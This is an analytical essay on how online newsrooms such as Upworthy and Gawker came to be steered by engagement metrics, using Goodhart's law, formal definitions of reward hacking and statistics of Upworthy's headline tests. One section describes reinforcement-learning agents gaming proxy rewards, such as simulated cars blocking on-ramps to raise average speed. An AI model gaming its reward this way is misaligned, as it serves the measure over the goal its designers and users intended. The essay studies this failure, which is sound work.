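# How newsrooms drifted toward engagement metrics: an early case of emergent institutional misalignment

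## How online newsrooms came to measure their readers

From about 2010, online news organizations began to base decisions on engagement, meaning their audience's measured clicks, time spent, comments and shares. Editors watched live counts of readers on office screens, tested headlines on visitors before choosing one, and shaped stories to be shared on Facebook. Most of these newsrooms said they had other purposes, such as informing the public, and critics complained that the numbers were changing what they published. If the critics were right, and if nobody intended the change, this is an early case of emergent institutional misalignment, in which an organization as a whole comes to pursue something other than its stated goal without any participant intending it. There is now a similar worry about language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which developers also tune to the responses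 of an audience.

### What newsrooms said they were for

In 1950 Arthur Hays Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, told an audience of journalists that a newspaper could explain the great issues or entertain its readers. "My vote goes for the paper that informs," he said, according to Rosen's *The Impossible Press* (1986). Journalists still say they believe some version of this. The Tow Center's *The Audience in the Mind's Eye* (2019), a study of how reporters picture their readers, describes serving the public as the ultimate purpose of journalism.

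Upworthy, an American site that started in 2012, set out to reach large audiences with "stuff that matters." Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Upworthy Research Archive* how Upworthy's staff searched the web for material that they found "awesome, meaningful, and visual" and believed could be more popular with better promotion. They then wrote new articles around it. Upworthy is harder to judge than a newspaper because a big audience was part of its stated goal. Growth was therefore part of success, and the open question was whether the material that spread still mattered.

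Christin (2014), a sociologist who studied web newsrooms in New York and Paris, called journalism both a public good and a commodity. Newspapers had long handled this tension by keeping journalists and business staff apart. At the Chicago Tribune, for example, the two groups took different elevators. Joseph Pulitzer argued in 1904 that editors and reporters belonged to a profession, while the people in the counting room were in business. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) traces the later "wall" between newsroom and business office to this idea.

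### Indifference to audience data in print

The business side of print news organizations handled audience research, and journalists mostly ignored it. The sociologist Herbert Gans studied four major American newsrooms in the 1970s and found journalists doubtful that such research could help them and reluctant to accept any procedure that called their news judgment into question. Part of their objection was practical, since the research identified recurring patterns but editors had to decide about individual stories. One editor complained to Gans that studies had found the most popular cover was a pretty girl on a red background, and asked how often a magazine could run that.

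Journalists also dismissed most letters from readers, often saying that people who write in are not typical. According to the Tow Center's account of studies from the period, reporters wrote instead for their editors, colleagues, sources and families. Robert Darnton, a historian who had worked briefly as a reporter at The New York Times, recalled that the paper's reporters wrote for one another as well as for the public.

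This indifference protected news judgment, but it also left journalists with a narrow idea of who was reading. Television had already faced this problem. Sociologists complained in the 1960s and 1970s that newscasts appealed only to the quarter of viewers with college degrees, and local stations responded by letting audience research shape their programs. When one Chicago station relied heavily on such research in the early 1990s, its ratings rose and its competitors were horrified by what they saw as sensationalism. Newsrooms were thus already drawn to audience numbers, and criticized for following them, before the web, and they had not served their public perfectly before then either.

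Newspaper publishers knew their total circulation, but nobody knew how many buyers had read a particular story. On the web, the server that delivers a page can record each delivery, so a count for each story was available whether or not journalists wanted it.

### Advertising paid by the view

The count mattered because money followed it. Each time a reader loads a web page, the publisher can show advertisements and charge for every showing, customarily at a price per thousand. If V is the number of times readers load an article, a the number of advertisements on the page and p the price per thousand showings, the revenue R is

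R = V × a × p / 1,000.

If each page carries two advertisements and advertisers pay an invented price of $5 per thousand impressions, an article that readers load 10,000 times earns $100, and one that they load a million times earns $10,000, though both may have cost the same to write. A cheap story with a large audience is therefore more profitable than an expensive one that few people open, regardless of their value to the public.

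*The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015), which draws on months of observation and interviews inside the industry, describes how articles became abundant online while older, more dependable advertising income dried up. A bigger audience was one way to compete for the advertising money that remained. Christin and Petre date the revenue crisis to the 2000s and conclude that web journalists could not ignore audience data the way their predecessors had. Stanford News (2018) reported, in an article on Christin's research, that more visitors and page views meant more money from advertisers.

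At Gawker Media, a network of blogs, the pressure reached individual writers. Petre found that the company calculated an "eCPM" for each member of the editorial staff. Gawker took the term from advertising, where it means the effective cost of a thousand views, and used it for a writer's salary per thousand unique visitors to their posts. Managers expected the figure to stay at or below $20, and writers who exceeded it for long risked dismissal. A writer earning $5,000 a month therefore had to bring in at least 250,000 unique visitors in that time.

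*Editorial Analytics*, a 2016 Reuters Institute report based on more than 30 interviews in Europe and North America, describes several newsrooms that did not depend on selling views. The Financial Times sold subscriptions. De Correspondent, a Dutch site without advertising, had over 40,000 paying subscribers and cared most about the number of new members. Its publisher looked at page views more out of fascination than as a guide to action. All of these newsrooms had audience data, so the incentive to maximize views seems to have come largely from how a newsroom made money, and less from having the data.

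### The measures and the A/B test

Eight measures recur throughout the history. The examples below follow one article and its readers.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impression | One showing of an item, such as a headline, to a visitor | A site shows the headline to 10,000 visitors: 10,000 impressions |
| Click | One visitor's choice to open the item, by mouse or by touch | 150 of those visitors open the article: 150 clicks |
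| Click-through rate | Clicks divided by impressions | 150 / 10,000 = 1.5 percent |
| Pageview | One loading of a page | A reader opens the article in the morning and again at night: two pageviews |
| Unique visitor | One browser or device that visits at least once in a given period, often a month | The reader uses a phone and a laptop: one person, but two unique visitors |
| Engaged time | Time during which a reader appears to be active on a page | The reader scrolls for 40 seconds, then leaves the page open over lunch: 40 seconds |
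| Share | One reader's passing on of the item through a social network | The reader posts the link on Facebook: one share |
| Referral traffic | Visits that reach a site through a link on another site | Thirty friends follow the link: 30 visits from Facebook |

The click rate of 1.5 percent is realistic. Upworthy's surviving tests had almost exactly that rate, with about 8.2 million clicks from 538 million impressions.

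These figures look more precise than they are. In August 2014 the Huffington Post celebrated 115 million unique visitors worldwide, as counted by the measurement firm ComScore, while its internal count was 368 million. Upworthy sometimes placed the headline it was testing at the bottom of a page, so it could count an impression for a visitor who never scrolled far enough to see the headline. Referral data was also incomplete. For one Guardian article in 2016, the newspaper's software traced 20 percent of readers to Facebook but could not identify the source of another 39 percent.

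A more serious problem is that none of these counts comes close to measuring whether a newsroom is serving its purpose. In 2014 Tony Haile, then chief executive of the analytics company Chartbeat, complained that people in the industry mistook clicking for reading, and he promoted engaged time as the better measure. But time on a page does not show that a reader learned anything. The Reuters Institute found that the best-developed measures were clicks, pageviews and unique users, which were used to buy and sell digital advertising. Measures of engagement and loyalty were less developed, and measures of impact, which mattered chiefly to editors, were poor. Newsrooms that wanted to be guided by evidence therefore had few ways to check whether they were informing the public.

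A/B tests gave editors a way to act on the counts. An A/B test shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares their responses. Suppose a site shows headline A to 10,000 visitors and headline B to another 10,000, and 150 people click on A and 190 on B. Because the visitors were assigned at random, the groups should be alike in everything else. If the two headlines were equally attractive, a gap at least this large would appear in only about three tests out of a hundred, so the editor has fair grounds to prefer B. The Huffington Post used such tests on headlines and pictures, and Upworthy built its publishing system around them. The tests measured which version drew more clicks from those visitors on that day, not whether the story deserved the attention or whether readers felt well served after opening it.

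### The organizations

By the end of 2013, commentators were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world, and Facebook users were sharing its articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, according to figures that Matias and colleagues cite. Gawker Media, under its founder Nick Denton, was older and more caustic. It had a reputation for following traffic more openly than any other publisher, and in 2014 it made a profit of $6.7 million on revenue of $45 million. BuzzFeed, which Jonah Peretti founded, also relied on audience data from its early days, though Peretti held that journalism had no single "god metric."

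The New York Times took the opposite approach. For years its representatives spoke dismissively of using such numbers in editorial decisions, and the paper limited reporters' access to them. But it was also a longtime client of Chartbeat, a New York company that sells newsrooms a dashboard with live figures on their readers. Around 2014 Chartbeat's customers included 80 percent of the most-visited publishers in the United States and outlets in 35 other countries, so newsrooms with very different habits were using much the same dashboard.

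Facebook's News Feed ranked the posts that each user might see, and this ranking largely determined a publisher's reach, meaning how many people Facebook showed an item to. Publishers that relied on referral traffic from Facebook therefore depended on a formula they did not control.

### Chronology, 2009 to 2026

- **2009:** Chartbeat launched its live dashboard.
- **2010:** Gawker Media switched its main measure from pageviews to unique visitors.
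- **2012:** Upworthy began publishing.
- **2012:** The Guardian built Ophan, its own live dashboard.
- **January 2013:** Upworthy ran the earliest headline tests that survive in its archive.
- **June 2013 to January 2014:** A technical fault probably interfered with random assignment in Upworthy's tests, according to a later notice from the Upworthy Research Archive (2024).
- **2014:** An internal Innovation Report at The New York Times warned that the paper was falling behind in getting its journalism to readers.
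- **March 2015:** Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year."
- **April 2015:** The surviving record of Upworthy's tests ended.
- **2016:** Facebook announced a ranking change that made headlines in the Upworthy style less visible.
- **2017:** Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide.
- **January 2018:** Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions," such as comments and shares.
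- **August 2021:** Matias and colleagues published the archive of 32,487 Upworthy experiments.
- **2023:** Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the Upworthy tests to study the effect of negative words on clicks.
- **May 2024:** Majid (2024), in *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*, reported the halving of Facebook's referrals to news sites.
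- **April 2026:** Meta changed its feeds in favor of creators' video, at heavy cost to the British publisher Digitalbox, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Facebook algorithm change in April 'crushed' audience reach for Digitalbox*.
- **July 2026:** BuzzFeed, by then under the control of Byron Allen, announced about 180 layoffs, or 35 percent of its staff, according to Katz (2026), in *BuzzFeed to Lay Off 35% of Workforce After Byron Allen Takeover*.
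- **October 2026:** Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reported a fall in search's share from 21 percent a year earlier.

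## What emergent institutional misalignment means, and the argument in five premises

Many online newsrooms had no good measure of whether they informed anyone, so they came to rely on engagement as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Using a proxy is ordinary and often sensible. A city editor who judges reporters by how often they make the front page is also using one. To claim that engagement led newsrooms astray, we need to explain exactly how a proxy fails, and then how an organization can go wrong when its members do not want it to.

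### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). This remark gave Goodhart's law its name. Later authors gave the law its better-known form, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The closely related Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

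The popular version is too sweeping. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) compares such cases in fields from economics to ecology and calls the phenomenon proxy failure. In an account for the University of Bonn (2023), the paper's authors describe a city that paid rat catchers for every tail they delivered. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had let them go to breed. But the authors add that pressure on a proxy does not necessarily make it useless, and much of their work concerns the forces that limit the damage.

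An exact definition therefore has to allow for proxies that a newsroom can pursue without harming its goal. A proxy fails when it correlated with the newsroom's goal under the old way of making decisions, the newsroom then tried to raise it, and the newsroom ended up serving the goal worse than before. A weaker correlation between clicks and quality does not by itself count as failure, because readers may still be better off.

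Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The mildest, regressional, occurs because a proxy is the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest score is picking partly for error. The headline with the most clicks is probably less valuable to readers than its click count suggests, though it is still the best pick if clicks are the only evidence. An editor can correct for this with a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, such as a short survey of readers.

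Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The livelier headlines in an ordinary newspaper may well belong to the better stories, but when writers engineer headlines for clicks, the one that gets the most clicks may promise something that isn't in the article. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

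In causal failure, someone raises the number in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Good reporting may lead readers to open more pages, so pageviews and quality rise together. But a site can also multiply its pageviews by splitting one article into ten pages, without changing the reporting. Telling writers to raise pageviews can cause this kind of failure, but choosing between two finished headlines cannot.

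Adversarial failure happens when other people respond to the metric with goals of their own, even if they mean no harm. Gawker Media compared writers' salaries with the visitors they attracted, so a writer who wanted to keep the job had reason to look for subjects that brought visitors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of result a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

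*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that regressional error does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection matters for newsrooms because, if regressional error counted as failure, every newsroom that used an imperfect metric would have failed. The damage critics alleged requires one of the other mechanisms, or a proxy that was wrong for the decision from the start.

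### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, have made the idea of a failed proxy precise. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they reward a simpler proxy. Reward hacking happens when the software scores well on the proxy but badly on the real task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it by comparison with a base policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. In a newsroom, the base policy is how editors made decisions before the proxy metric influenced them.

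J(π, R) is how well a policy π serves the true goal R on average, and J(π, P) is its average score on the proxy P. The definition has two parts.

- P is a correlated proxy for R if their correlation r is above zero across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for P, leaves the true goal worse served than the base policy did: J(π, R) < J(base, R). The proxy is hackable if a policy with the highest possible proxy score does this.

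The correlation requirement excludes measures that nobody had reason to trust. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the goal, the outcome would be bad, but it would be odd to say a proxy had failed. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold, so a mediocre result does not count as hacking merely because a better one was possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow. The true goal is to minimize total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed is associated with shorter commuting time. When the researchers trained the automated cars on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps. This let highway traffic move freely and raised average speed, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Simulated commuting time was about 25 times that under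 the base policy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier and much stricter definition. It calls a proxy P and a goal R hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders: J(π₁, P) < J(π₂, P) while J(π₁, R) > J(π₂, R). Its example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

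Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary freely, including by choosing among actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or rank them all equally. They concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

By that standard, clicks are a hackable proxy for informing the public because one can imagine a front page that is important but dull and another that is trivial but popular. This is true of every newsroom, including those that never went wrong, so the standard is useful as a warning but not as evidence that harm occurred. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for a historical case because it might not apply. A newsroom that followed clicks but served its readers as well as before would not have hacked the proxy.

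The base policy for a newsroom in 2014 should be what it would have published that year, with the same money and staff, if engagement had not steered it. Its practice in 2004 is not a fair comparison, because advertising income had fallen since then and the newsroom could not simply have carried on as before. The old practice was also not ideal, since print editors had largely ignored their readers. Nobody could observe the base policy directly, so any estimate has to come from experiments or from comparisons between newsrooms.

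### Choosing the most clickable headline

Suppose that a newsroom writes n headlines and publishes the one with the highest click appeal, C. Let V be a headline's value to the reader, meaning how much the reader gains from it and from the article behind it. Assume that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Headlines with click appeal c then have an average value of r × c. The expected value of the winner is therefore

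E[V of the winner] = r × E[highest C among n headlines].

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the expected maximum for each n. Multiplying that maximum by r gives the expected change in value, in standard deviations, compared with picking a headline from the pool at random.

| Headlines (n) | Expected click appeal of the winner | Change in value if r = 0.3 | Change in value if r = −0.2 |
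|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | +0.35 | −0.23 |
| 25 | 1.97 | +0.59 | −0.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | −0.50 |

With five headlines and r = 0.3, the winner's expected value is 1.16 × 0.3 = 0.35, higher than about 64 percent of the pool. With r = −0.2, it is −0.23, higher than only about 41 percent. More headlines magnify the effect in either direction, though with diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 25 adds 0.80 to the winner's click appeal, and going from 25 to 100 adds only 0.54. Noise in real headline tests shrinks these effects but does not reverse them.

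In this model, selection from a fixed pool does worse than chance only when r is negative. The correlation can be negative among headlines for one story even if good stories attract more readers across the whole site. Five headlines for the same story all lead to the same article, so they may differ little in value to the reader and much more in how far they exaggerate or how much they hold back.

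Click appeal can be written as value plus a gap, which stands for everything else that makes people click. For r to be negative, the gap must tend to be larger where value is lower, and it must vary more than value does. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove, again for normal variables, that if value varies more than the gap, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the goal, even though the proxy becomes less and less informative among the top scorers. They call this outcome benign. Their condition could hold across a site's stories but fail across the headlines for a single story.

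Comparison with a random pick also overstates the benefit of clicks, because editors did not pick at random. If an editor's judgment had a correlation of 0.5 with value to the reader (an invented figure), the editor's favorite among five headlines would have an expected value of 0.58. Choosing by click counts instead, with a correlation of 0.3, would lower the expected value to 0.35. This loss of 0.23 is as large as the harm, relative to a random pick, from choosing by a measure with a correlation of -0.2, even though clicks and value are positively correlated. Choosing by clicks can therefore be better than relying on a mediocre editor but worse than relying on a good one. A newsroom could avoid the loss by using clicks only to choose between headlines that its editors considered equally good.

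Assuming bell curves is also generous, because they make extreme values very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when the gap is normally distributed. If the gap has a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge gaps are more common than huge values, the law can become strong, and among the top scorers, higher proxy scores go with lower goal values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large gaps accompany low value, and the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum as selection gets stricter. A false report of a celebrity's death would be a headline of this kind, because its enormous appeal would not come from its value.

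Mild selection is safer under almost any assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with all gains in standard deviations,

gain in the goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)],

where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. If the base policy is a random pick, choosing the best of n headlines gives D = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). With r = 0.3 and two headlines, the gain in click appeal is 0.56 and the penalty, meaning the whole square root, comes to 0.55, so readers are certain to gain on average, if only slightly, even if the relationship between clicks and value is not normal. With five headlines the gain is 1.16 and the penalty is 1.27. The guarantee disappears, although readers may still benefit.

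### When writers reshape the pool

Newsroom writers see which headlines won yesterday and write more like them today, so selection changes the pool of headlines as well as choosing from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how this kind of process can go wrong in general. A measure that works for typical options can fail for extreme ones, and optimizing too hard leads away from typical options. After a year, the pool may contain headlines that nobody in the newsroom would once have written.

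In a simple example, a writer has ten hours for each article. An hour of reporting adds one point of value and one point of click appeal, while an hour of packaging (work on the headline, picture and framing) adds two points of click appeal and no value. A writer who reports for eight hours and packages for two produces an article with a value of 8 and a click appeal of 12. When editors start promoting whatever gets the most clicks, writers shift to four hours of reporting and six of packaging. Value falls to 4 and click appeal rises to 16.

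If some writers are also more talented than others, and talent adds equally to value and click appeal, then the most-clicked articles are the best articles in both periods. An editor who checked whether popular work was better would find a perfect correlation both before and after the change, even though the average value of the articles had fallen by half. The correlation supports using clicks to choose among today's articles, but it doesn't show how the articles as a whole have changed. To find that out, someone has to compare today's articles with those the newsroom produced, or would have produced, under its base policy.

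The two dangers therefore require different evidence. A headline test can show which option readers click on, and a reader survey added to the test could estimate r, but neither would detect a slow change in what writers offer. Individual writers also find such a change hard to resist, because those who keep reporting for eight hours lose promotion to those who don't.

### "Institutional" and "emergent"

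Institutional misalignment means that an organization "pursues" something other than its stated goal. Because an organization has no mind, "pursues" has to mean something outsiders can check. A newsroom pursues engagement if its routines regularly select whatever raises engagement, even at the expense of the stated goal, and continue to do so after individual people leave. Drift is the gradual movement toward this state while the proxy metric holds steady or improves.

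Misalignment is emergent when it arises from the interaction of people, software and incentives without any participant aiming at the result. Participants can still foresee the result, as when an editor notices that the site is becoming shallower and regrets it, but continues because the site needs income. They can also aim at clicks without aiming at worse journalism, since many people in newsrooms hoped that a larger audience would serve the mission. The participants include people outside the newsroom, such as the programmers of a dashboard or of a social network's ranking system, who might never have thought about the newsroom's goal.

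Under this definition, a tabloid that openly wants traffic and gets it is not misaligned, however much it misleads its readers, because it is doing what it set out to do. This is uncomfortable because it seems to reward publishers for low ambitions, but misalignment is a mismatch between goal and conduct, not a measure of total harm.

A cynical editor who fills a serious newspaper with gossip to earn a bonus may make the paper serve the wrong goal for a while. This misalignment is not emergent, because one person's intention causes it, and it would probably end if the publisher dismissed the editor. It would be emergent if the paper had promoted the editor for bringing in high traffic and would promote a similar one next. Dismissing one editor would not help then, because the paper's routines would be selecting for cynicism.

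In the last case, an honest staff jointly produces something none of them would endorse. Suppose ten section editors each fill one place on a site's front page. Each has two sound stories, one about a crime and one about something else, and chooses between them based on past clicks. Eight choose the crime story. Each choice is defensible, but together they give readers the impression that crime dominates their city. If all ten editors would reject the page on seeing it as a whole, and the same thing happens every day, this is emergent institutional misalignment. If they would be satisfied with the page, either the newsroom never had the goal it professed or its staff's values have changed.

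### Neighboring ideas

Mission drift, a term common in writing about nonprofits, is broader than emergent institutional misalignment. It covers any gradual departure from an organization's purpose, including one that the board discussed and approved, and it does not require a metric. Emergent misalignment through engagement would be one kind of mission drift, with a specific mechanism and an outcome that nobody was aiming for.

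Surrogation happens in a manager's mind. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, define it as losing sight of the strategy a measure is meant to represent and acting as though the measure were the strategy. An editor who thinks a million clicks make a story important has surrogated. They found that managers surrogated less when they had helped select the strategy. Their *Lost in translation* (2012) reports two experiments in which surrogation was less common among managers whose pay depended on several measures of a strategy. Surrogation could help cause institutional misalignment, but misalignment can occur without it, since the ten editors in the crime example could all know that clicks are not the same as importance.

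Value capture goes further, because it changes what people want. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes someone with rich and subtle values who enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over." Nguyen's paper *Value Capture* (2024) gives step counts, Twitter likes and citation rates as examples, and explains that crisp numbers attract people partly because they help them justify themselves to others. An editor could use such numbers to defend a decision in a meeting. If a newsroom's whole staff had undergone value capture, they might fully endorse its output, so asking whether they approved would no longer reveal a problem. An observer would have to judge the output against their earlier views or the newsroom's stated goal.

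Principal-agent problems arise when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this idea from economics to AI systems. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does (hidden action) or to judge the agent's abilities beforehand (hidden information). The cynical editor, whose publisher cannot watch every decision, fits this standard picture. But LaCroix notes that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for such problems between people, since poor information alone can lead a well-meaning agent to do what the principal does not want. This comes close to the case of the honest staff, except that nobody there needs to hide anything, or even to know anything a colleague does not, because the trouble can come from the combined effect of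 visible and defensible choices.

LaCroix also stresses that a system can have several principals with different interests. A newsroom answers to owners, advertisers, readers and its own professional standards, and if advertisers are the principal, a site that maximizes views may be perfectly aligned. Emergent institutional misalignment avoids this ambiguity only by using the newsroom's own stated goal as the standard.

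In machine learning, "emergent misalignment" acquired a different meaning in 2025. Researchers use it for a single language model that becomes harmful across many subjects after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In the newsroom case, an organization is misaligned, and this can happen without anyone in it behaving badly.

### The argument

The claim that newsrooms are an early case of emergent institutional misalignment rests on five premises.

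- **P1.** The newsrooms had a goal that was distinct from engagement.
- **P2.** Engagement came to steer their decisions.
- **P3.** This moved what they published away from the goal.
- **P4.** Nobody aimed at that result.
- **P5.** The gap between output and goal was measurable at the time.

P1 to P3 amount to institutional misalignment if the movement went far enough to become a settled pattern. If P4 also holds, the misalignment is emergent. P5 supports the further claim that newsrooms could have noticed what was happening and acted sooner, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on P5.

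The premises must all be true of the same newsroom. Combining a noble goal from The New York Times, devotion to traffic from Gawker and misleading headlines from Upworthy would describe a misaligned newsroom that never existed. Even for a single newsroom, if each of the first four premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent.

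P1 would be false if a newsroom's statements about informing the public were only for show. Internal records could establish this, for instance if editors had always chosen traffic over informing the public when the two conflicted, long before they had a dashboard. Upworthy's stated goal already included a large audience for "stuff that matters," so it meets P1 only if a popular item could fail to count as mattering. If the staff counted whatever spread as mattering, Upworthy had no separate goal to drift away from.

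A newsroom that watched the numbers but made the same decisions it would have made without them would be evidence against P2. The publisher of De Correspondent, who looked at pageviews mostly out of fascination, seems to have been in this position. The best way to test whether the figures influenced decisions would be to withhold them from some editors at random and compare their choices with their colleagues'.

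P3 is the most demanding premise because it makes a claim about cause as well as quality. It would fail if articles served the stated goal at least as well as they would have under the base policy, or if they got worse for another reason. Newsrooms were losing advertising income, and a site with half its reporters might publish thinner work whether or not anyone looked at clicks. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore not be enough to support P3. A study would have to compare newsrooms with similar resources but different uses of metrics, or measure the effect of particular decisions based on engagement.

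A memo in which managers agreed to give up informing readers in exchange for traffic would refute P4. Evidence that managers set traffic targets would not, because they may have believed that traffic and good journalism went together. Cases in which people knew of the damage and carried on are harder to judge. P4 is still literally true if they regretted the damage and did not seek it, but the longer they knowingly continued, the less the word "emergent" explains and the more the case looks like an ordinary decision to put money first.

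P5 would be false if no affordable method available in those years could have shown whether a newsroom was drifting. The Reuters Institute's finding in 2016 that measures of impact were poor counts against this premise, but only partly, because newsrooms may have lacked good measures because they hadn't tried to develop them. A researcher with ten years of archived articles can find a trend that no editor could have seen in one month's data, so the relevant evidence is what a newsroom could have collected at the time, and how soon the answer would have been clear enough to act on.

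## Headline testing at Upworthy

Upworthy is the best place to check whether engagement steered a newsroom's decisions (premise P2), because the site A/B tested every article and a record of the tests survives. The record shows in great detail which headlines attracted clicks, but it provides much less evidence about P3, which requires that the tests moved Upworthy's output away from "stuff that matters."

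### From 25 drafts to one headline

Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for each story, according to Robertson and colleagues, and only the most promising went into a test. Staff combined each headline with a picture, and sometimes a short text, into a "package." A test usually compared four or five packages (called "arms" by researchers), which editors chose by judgment. With four headlines and two pictures, for example, they might test only four of the eight possible packages, so they could not always tell whether the headline or the picture had made the difference.

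When someone opened a page on Upworthy.com, the software picked one package at random and displayed it, typically in a sidebar beside the article. The site ran only one test at a time. Editors followed each package's impressions and clicks on a dashboard in a system that staff called the Farm.

The dashboard also showed a score labeled "significance." A former lead engineer told Matias and colleagues that the software compared a package's click-through rate on each page carrying the test with the combined rate of all packages from earlier tests on that page, then merged thousands of these comparisons into one number. A package could therefore score well because that day's visitors clicked more than earlier visitors had, even if it was no better than its current rivals. Statisticians, by contrast, call a result significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. Upworthy's engineers also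 kept changing the score's formula, so the same score could mean different things in different months.

Editors watched these figures as they came in and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They could then publish one of the packages across the site or write new ones and test again. They sometimes chose a package that had not performed best.

Stopping a test as soon as the numbers look convincing makes false winners more common. Suppose an editor checks two equally good headlines up to ten times at regular intervals, stopping when the gap is one that chance would produce only 5 percent of the time in a single check. The editor will declare a false winner in about 19 percent of such tests. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026), which uses Upworthy's tests to judge simulated readers, warns for this reason that the archived winners have no verified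 error rate.

According to Matias and colleagues, Upworthy's writers and editors also had no concept of a control group. They tested the packages they expected to be most influential against one another, so they learned only which of several sensational headlines got the most clicks. A control could have been the plain headline an editor would have written without thinking about clicks, which is close to the base policy defined in the previous section. With a control in every test, Upworthy would have known how many clicks its style was adding, and it could have asked readers of both versions whether the article was worth their time.

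The visitors in a test were not typical readers either. Many had come to the site because a friend had shared an Upworthy article on social media. Staff believed that when an article about a celebrity was spreading widely, the celebrity's fans could temporarily make up most of the test audience. Random assignment made each test's comparison fair, but the winning headline was the one that day's visitors preferred, and Upworthy then used it to reach people who might be quite different.

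### How much of a winner's lead was luck

The archive contains 32,487 tests with 150,817 arms, 538,272,878 impressions and 8,182,674 clicks. The totals are enormous, but each decision rested on a small share of them. The average arm received

538,272,878 / 150,817 ≈ 3,569 impressions and

8,182,674 / 150,817 ≈ 54 clicks.

If visitors click independently of one another, a count that should be N on average will typically miss by about √N. A package that deserves 54 clicks will often get 47 or 61. The relative standard error, meaning the typical size of the error as a share of the true click-through rate, is therefore about

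1 / √54 ≈ 14 percent.

Suppose an editor tests five equally effective headlines. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner will look about 1.16 × 14 ≈ 16 percent better than it is, and the apparent loser about 16 percent worse. If all five have a true click-through rate of 1.52 percent, the editor can expect a best rate of about 1.76 percent and a worst of about 1.28 percent, and may well conclude that the wording mattered.

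The medians are similar to these averages, which suggests that a few very large tests did not distort them. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 201 clicks and four packages per test, or about 50 clicks per package. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports a median of 3,178 impressions per headline in 3,603 two-headline tests, which would mean about 48 clicks per headline at the average click rate.

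Upworthy did no power analysis, meaning it did not calculate before a test how many visitors it would need to detect a difference of a given size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one headline was 10 percent better than another, at the usual 5 percent significance level, Upworthy would have needed about 107,000 impressions per headline, 30 times the average of 3,569. With the average number of impressions, the difference had to be about 60 percent for a test to have the same chance of detecting it.

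Some differences between headlines were very unlikely to be luck. Robertson and colleagues give an example in which two headlines for the same story had click-through rates of 0.92 and 0.21 percent, or about 33 clicks against 7 with an average number of impressions. But if the true rates of headlines for one story typically differed from their average by only 10 percent (an invented figure), the headline with the highest measured rate out of five would appear to lead the average by about 20 percent, and only about a third of that lead would be real.

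This noise did little harm when editors were choosing a single headline. The test would usually find a headline that was much better than the others, and if the candidates were equally good, it didn't matter which one they picked. The risk was greater when editors drew lessons from the results. An editor who saw a headline with the word "awful" win by 16 percent had almost no evidence about the effect of that word, but could easily remember it the next day.

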